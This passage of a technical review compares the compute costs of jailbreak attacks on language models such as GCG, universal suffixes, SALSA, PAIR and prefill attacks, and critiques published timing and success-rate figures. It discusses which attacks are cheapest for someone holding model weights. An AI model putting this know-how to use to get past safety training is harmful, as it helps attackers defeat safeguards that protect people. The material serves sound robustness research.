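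Xiu and colleagues attribute their method's results to suffixes that are both fluent and short, averaging about three tokens on this model. But their method also had an advantage in the test, because it regularly samples replies from the target and uses them to choose what to aim for next. In these experiments the replies came through the defence, so the search could adapt to each defence, and a request counted as broken if any reply during the search succeeded. GCG's search uses the model's gradients and probabilities, which carry no information about a defence wrapped around the model. The 99% under SmoothLLM is the success rate of an adaptive search with repeated tries, so it is weak evidence of how often one of its finished suffixes would survive random character changes.

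## Measurements of what the attacks cost to compute

A suffix found in one minute and one found in two hours count equally toward an attack's success rate. The difference in time matters to an attacker with one graphics card, and to a developer who wants to test a model on thousands of requests. The fairest first comparison is the number of times each attack has to run the model, because this doesn't depend on the hardware.

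### Operations per search

A forward pass runs the model once on a text. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, so a gradient takes about as much as three forward passes. A GCG step with the usual 512 candidates needs one gradient and 512 forward passes, equivalent to about 515 forward passes. A step of an embedding-space attack needs only the gradient, so a GCG step takes about 172 times as much computation.

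Over the usual 500 steps, GCG needs 257,500 forward-pass equivalents. The embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues produced the wanted opening of the reply after about nine steps, or 27 equivalents. GCG therefore needs about 9,500 times as much computation, which supports their estimate of four orders of magnitude. But many GCG searches succeed long before step 500. Jeong and colleagues report that GCG needed an average of 138 steps on Llama 2 7B and 25 on Mistral 7B. At 138 steps, the ratio falls to about 2,600.

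GCG uses nearly all of its compute to score candidates, and computing the gradient takes only 0.6% of the compute in a step. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which used GCG to reconstruct a model's input from its output, counts 700 steps with 700 candidates each as 490,700 forward passes. This total includes one extra pass per step for the gradient, and counting three instead would raise it by 0.3%.

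Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, convert passes into floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ FLOPs to process $L$ tokens. For seven billion parameters and 100 tokens, that is 1.4 trillion FLOPs (1.4 TFLOP), so a GCG step takes about 720 TFLOP and a full run about 360,000 TFLOP. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU, can do at most 312 TFLOP per second in the usual number format. A full run therefore takes at least 19 minutes on one A100, unless the program stores and reuses the computation for the request, which is the same for every candidate.

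### Why the reported times differ

Published times for a single GCG suffix vary far more than this calculation suggests. The longest, 1.8 hours, comes from the comparison with PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The shortest comes from *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), which used A800 GPUs, 512 candidates and at most 250 steps. *Sockpuppetting* reports compute in A100-hours, for 512 candidates and at most 500 steps.

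| Source | Target | Average time per GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 74 seconds |
| ASETF | Llama 2 | 234 seconds |
| *SALSA* | Llama 2 13B | 367 seconds |
| *Sockpuppetting* | Llama 3.1 8B | 864 seconds |
| Mu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 1,097 seconds |
| Mu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 1,635 seconds |

The two 7B models in the table have the same architecture, so a step takes about equally long on both, and the 15-fold difference in average time must come from the number of steps. A search stops when it succeeds. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna but only 58% of those to Llama 2, where the failed searches ran to the limit. The average time therefore depends partly on how often the attack fails.

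ASETF's baseline of 234 seconds is too short for a full 500-step run on one A100 without shortcuts. Early stopping may also explain this time, but fewer steps or more hardware would explain it equally well. Suffix length has a smaller effect on run time. When Mu and colleagues used 30 tokens instead of 20, the time on Llama 2 7B rose by 17%.

Some measurements also include more than the search. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on an L40S GPU to attack 200 requests, or 54 to 180 seconds per request. They tried only 1,280 candidates per request, in 10 steps of 128, while a search in *Sockpuppetting* could score up to 256,000 candidates in 864 seconds. Much of the difference in speed is probably because Ehghaghi and colleagues also had the target write a reply after every step and a second model judge it. Writing text one token at a time leaves most of a GPU's capacity idle.

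The times for newer attacks are therefore only meaningful next to the GCG time from the same experiment. ASETF took 105 seconds per suffix, a little less than half the time GCG took in that experiment. LARGO took an average of 6.4 rounds of about 25 seconds each, or about 160 seconds. The ASETF and LARGO times come from different experiments, so they don't show that ASETF is faster.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that PAIR takes 34 seconds and costs about three cents per jailbreak. PAIR has an advantage over GCG because it needs only a few dozen queries, but the attacker doesn't run a GPU during those 34 seconds. The three cents pay for running the models on other companies' servers. PAIR also did poorly against Llama 2, as did GCG, which succeeded on 2% of requests.

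### Spreading the cost over many requests

A universal suffix takes more compute to find than a suffix for a single request, but an attacker has to find it only once. With 25 requests in the loss, each candidate needs 25 forward passes, so a full run on one model takes up to 6.4 million forward-pass equivalents. Divided among the 388 new requests in the transfer test by Zou and colleagues, that is about 16,600 per request, or 6% of the compute needed to search for a separate suffix for each one.

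*Sockpuppetting* measured both costs, in A100-hours:

| Target | One suffix per request | One universal suffix | Requests needed for the universal suffix to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.18 | 6 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.22 | 6 | 28 |

Each universal suffix took between 17 and 33 times as much compute as one separate suffix, close to the factor of 25 predicted from the operation count. The universal suffixes also tended to work better. On Gemma and Llama, the separate suffixes hardly improved on the bare requests, so using universal suffixes to save compute lost no effectiveness on those models.

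A trained translator such as ASETF's also has to earn back a fixed cost. Suppose training took 24 hours on eight GPUs, which is an assumption and not a published figure. The saving over GCG is 234 − 105 = 129 seconds per suffix, so the translator pays for itself after

$$\frac{24 \times 3600 \times 8}{129} \approx 5{,}360$$

suffixes, if each search runs on one GPU. That is ten times the number of requests in AdvBench. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If GCG took 1,097 seconds, as it did for Mu and colleagues, the translator would pay for itself after about 700 suffixes. An attacker who moves to a model with a different embedding table would have to train the translator again. LARGO has no such cost, because the target model does the decoding.

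An attacker with the weights can use a prefill attack, which takes less compute than any of these. The attacker writes the start of a compliant reply into the model's turn and lets the model continue, so no optimization is needed. *Sockpuppetting* tried three simple openings on each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. It succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma, 90% for Llama and 99% for Qwen. The whole experiment took about 7 A100-hours, including generating and judging the replies, while the separate GCG searches took about 64 A100-hours for the optimization alone. On open models, GCG therefore has little practical value unless the attacker wants text that can be pasted into another system.

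### Fewer operations per suffix

Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG is 33 times as fast as GCG on Llama 2 7B. A Soft-GCG step scores no candidates, so by operation count it should take about 1/172 of the computation of a GCG step. The smaller reported speedup is plausible because Soft-GCG may need more steps than GCG, and computing one gradient at a time uses less of a GPU's capacity than scoring a batch of 512 candidates.

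Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove the backward pass instead. They record a model's internal activations and the true gradients on a set of training prompts, then fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the activations:

$$\hat g = A h + b,$$

where $h$ is the activation in a middle layer, and $A$ and $b$ come from ordinary regression. During an attack, the program runs the model only up to that layer.

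The headline result is for an attack that moves the request's embeddings by a single gradient step. On Qwen3 4B, successful attacks rose from 0.65 to 4.11 per second, a 532% increase. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, so the gain comes from making many more attempts per second. This could help a developer who needs many adversarial examples for training, but it is little use to someone who wants an answer to one particular request. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5 3B, training the predictor took 159 to 260 seconds, and the method saved time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks.

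In GCG, the predicted gradient only decides which tokens make the shortlist, and the search still scores the candidates exactly. Success rates on HarmBench hardly changed:

| Target | Random suffix, no search | GCG | GCG with predicted gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |

Without the gradient, Ciosek and colleagues' search ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast. This is surprising because the gradient makes up only 0.6% of the operations when each step scores 512 candidates. They probably scored far fewer. A backward pass on one text also uses a GPU less efficiently than a large batch of forward passes, so it takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations.

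The unchanged success rates fit the earlier finding that GCG's exact scoring matters more than its gradient. They also raise the question of whether the predictor is needed. Ciosek and colleagues compared it with random suffixes chosen without a search. They did not compare it with a search that draws candidates at random and scores them exactly, which needs neither a backward pass nor a predictor and came close to GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison.

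*Mask-GCG* tries to save work by shortening the suffix. It gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, adds a penalty that pushes the weights down, and deletes tokens whose weight falls below a threshold, unless the deletion raises the loss. For 20-token suffixes, the results were:

| Target | Tokens removed | Time with GCG | Time with Mask-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.8% | 1,097 seconds | 779 seconds |
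| Vicuna 7B | 1.4% | 74 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.2% | 1,635 seconds | 1,500 seconds |

Most of the 29% time saving on Llama 2 7B must come from searches that finish in fewer steps. Removing one suffix token in 20 speeds up each step only slightly, since the model also has to process the request, the template and the wanted opening. Mu and colleagues attribute the saving to the smaller search space. Chance may also play a part, since they used only 50 requests, and on Vicuna the saving disappeared with 30-token suffixes (117 seconds against 116). Their finding that GCG's suffixes contain few useless tokens is more reliable.

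Running fewer steps would save more than reducing the computation in each step. Jeong and colleagues, who spread the tokens over the positions where the model is most vulnerable, cut the average number of steps on Llama 2 7B from 138 to 40.5. On Mistral, where GCG was already fast, the number fell only from 25 to 19. Xiao and colleagues also report shorter optimization times with BOSS, whose short searches an attacker with several GPUs could run in parallel.

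### Sampling from earlier suffixes

*SALSA*'s generator, which learns from earlier GCG suffixes instead of searching, produces 100 suffixes in 0.041 seconds. AmpleGCG-Plus, a language model trained for the same purpose, takes 3.46 seconds, and GCG takes 367 seconds to produce one suffix. On Llama 2 13B, at least one of SALSA's 100 suffixes worked on 96% of requests, compared with 22% for GCG's single suffix.

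The 0.041 seconds cover only writing the suffixes. The attacker also has to send 100 prompts per request and find out which replies are useful, which takes far longer. If each prompt and its reply total 350 tokens, processing all 100 still takes only about 900 TFLOP, less than a single GCG step on the same model. Against a commercial system, however, the attacker pays for every reply, and 100 similar prompts in a row are easy to notice.

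The number of tries accounts for most of the success rate:

| Suffixes tried per request | Success on Llama 2 13B | Expected from independent tries at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The last column shows the success rates expected if every suffix had the same 5% chance on every request, and they are close to the reported rates. A single SALSA suffix therefore rarely works, and the method succeeds because each try takes little compute. GCG had only one try in the comparison.

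SALSA's training data also required no new searches, because the 1,686 suffixes came from the collection that *SALSA* credits to Ben-Tov and colleagues. An attacker could skip the generator and use the collection directly. On GPT-4o, 100 suffixes drawn at random from it succeeded on 32% of requests, against 45% for 100 generated ones. With 100 requests, that 13-point gap is only borderline evidence that the generator adds anything. Once someone has published a large set of suffixes, the compute needed for a GCG search is no longer much of an obstacle for later attackers.

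### Success rates that account for cost

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a success rate with a discount for effort. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of steps after the first and $N$ the maximum allowed. They tested GCG with up to 250 steps, PAIR with up to 20, and a method that rewrites the request once. GCG's scores fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points and PAIR's by 3.4 to 12, while the single rewrite lost nothing.

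PAIR's score fell by exactly a fifth on all three target models, for example from 60% to 48%. The program always used all 20 steps, so every success received the largest possible discount, which is a fifth. PAIR's discounted score therefore adds no information to its ordinary success rate. The measure also applies the same discount to a full run of 20 PAIR steps and a full run of 250 GCG steps, and it ignores the candidates that GCG scores within a step. Menon and Cheng want to penalize calls to the target because each one gives a monitoring system a chance to notice the attack. But GCG needs the weights, so an attacker normally runs the search on private hardware, which has no monitoring system.

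Ehghaghi and colleagues measure compute directly. Their risk-compute curves plot the share of requests broken against the average number of FLOPs spent per request. From each curve they take the compute at which an attack has broken half of the requests. Besides GCG and PAIR, they tested a set of eight handwritten disguises, such as role-play and encoded text, and applied one at random per step. The results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on HarmBench were:

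| Model | GCG, compute to break half | Disguises, compute to break half | GCG, success in 10 steps | Disguises, success in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20 TFLOP | 8 TFLOP | 99% | 99% |
| 3B | 174 TFLOP | 13 TFLOP | 81% | 98% |
| 7B | 400 TFLOP | 23 TFLOP | 73% | 94% |

On the 7B model, GCG needed about 400 TFLOP to succeed on half of the requests. That is 17 times as much compute as the disguises needed and about ten times as much as PAIR, which needed 39 TFLOP. The ranking is probably right, but the GCG figures are weak evidence about optimized suffixes. By the paper's formula, a GCG step on the 7B model takes roughly 150 to 240 TFLOP, so 400 TFLOP is enough for two or three steps. After three steps, at least 17 of the 20 suffix tokens are still the original exclamation marks. If half of the requests had succeeded by then, the model would probably answer many of them after a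 slight change to the prompt, or the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was lenient.

The totals for the low-compute attacks are also doubtful. They are supposed to include the judge's compute, but with the text lengths given in the paper, one call to the judge would take about 32 TFLOP, more than the reported total for the disguises on any of the three models.

Training also affected how much computation the attacks needed. GCG succeeded only 36% of the time against Qwen3 4B after ten steps. Against a version with extra safety training, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used only natural-language attacks and so did not prepare the model for unusual token sequences.

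Suffixes made on another model succeeded on 15% of requests when used on Qwen3 8B. Success levelled off after the first few steps, so more compute on the source model didn't help. The paper's results section gives the source as the smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B, but its set-up section gives it as Tulu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. The discrepancy matters for the claim that transfer saves compute, because a search on Tulu 3 would take about as much compute as a direct search on the target.

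### Larger models

GCG needed 20 times as much compute to break half of the requests on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. Most of the increase reflects the model's size rather than its resistance to the attack. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each forward pass takes about 15 times as much compute, and the number of passes rose by only about a third. GCG's ten-step success rate fell from 99% to 73%, which is better evidence that the larger model was harder to attack. The disguises' success rate fell by only five points over the same range.

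Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, because the success rate fell with each increase in size, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-OSS 20B. But the models also differ in other ways, since they come from three developers and only GPT-OSS is a reasoning model. On requests for harmful code, the two small models had nearly equal success rates, 66.1% and 63.4%, while the rate for GPT-OSS was 12.3%. Each search ran for 200 steps of 100 candidates, which is 8% of the usual total number of candidates, and a longer search might break a large model that a search this short does not.

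Comparisons between model sizes within one family give mixed results. Soft-GCG succeeded much less often on larger Gemma 3 models, as did GCG on larger Qwen2.5 models. Mu and colleagues found the opposite on Llama 2, with 58% success on the 7B model and 74% on the 13B, but they used 50 requests per model, so the difference could be chance. Jeong and colleagues needed almost the same number of GCG steps for both Llama 2 sizes, 138 and 142. *SALSA* tried 100 suffixes on each request and got at least one harmful reply to every request, even from Olmo 3.1, which has 32 billion parameters.
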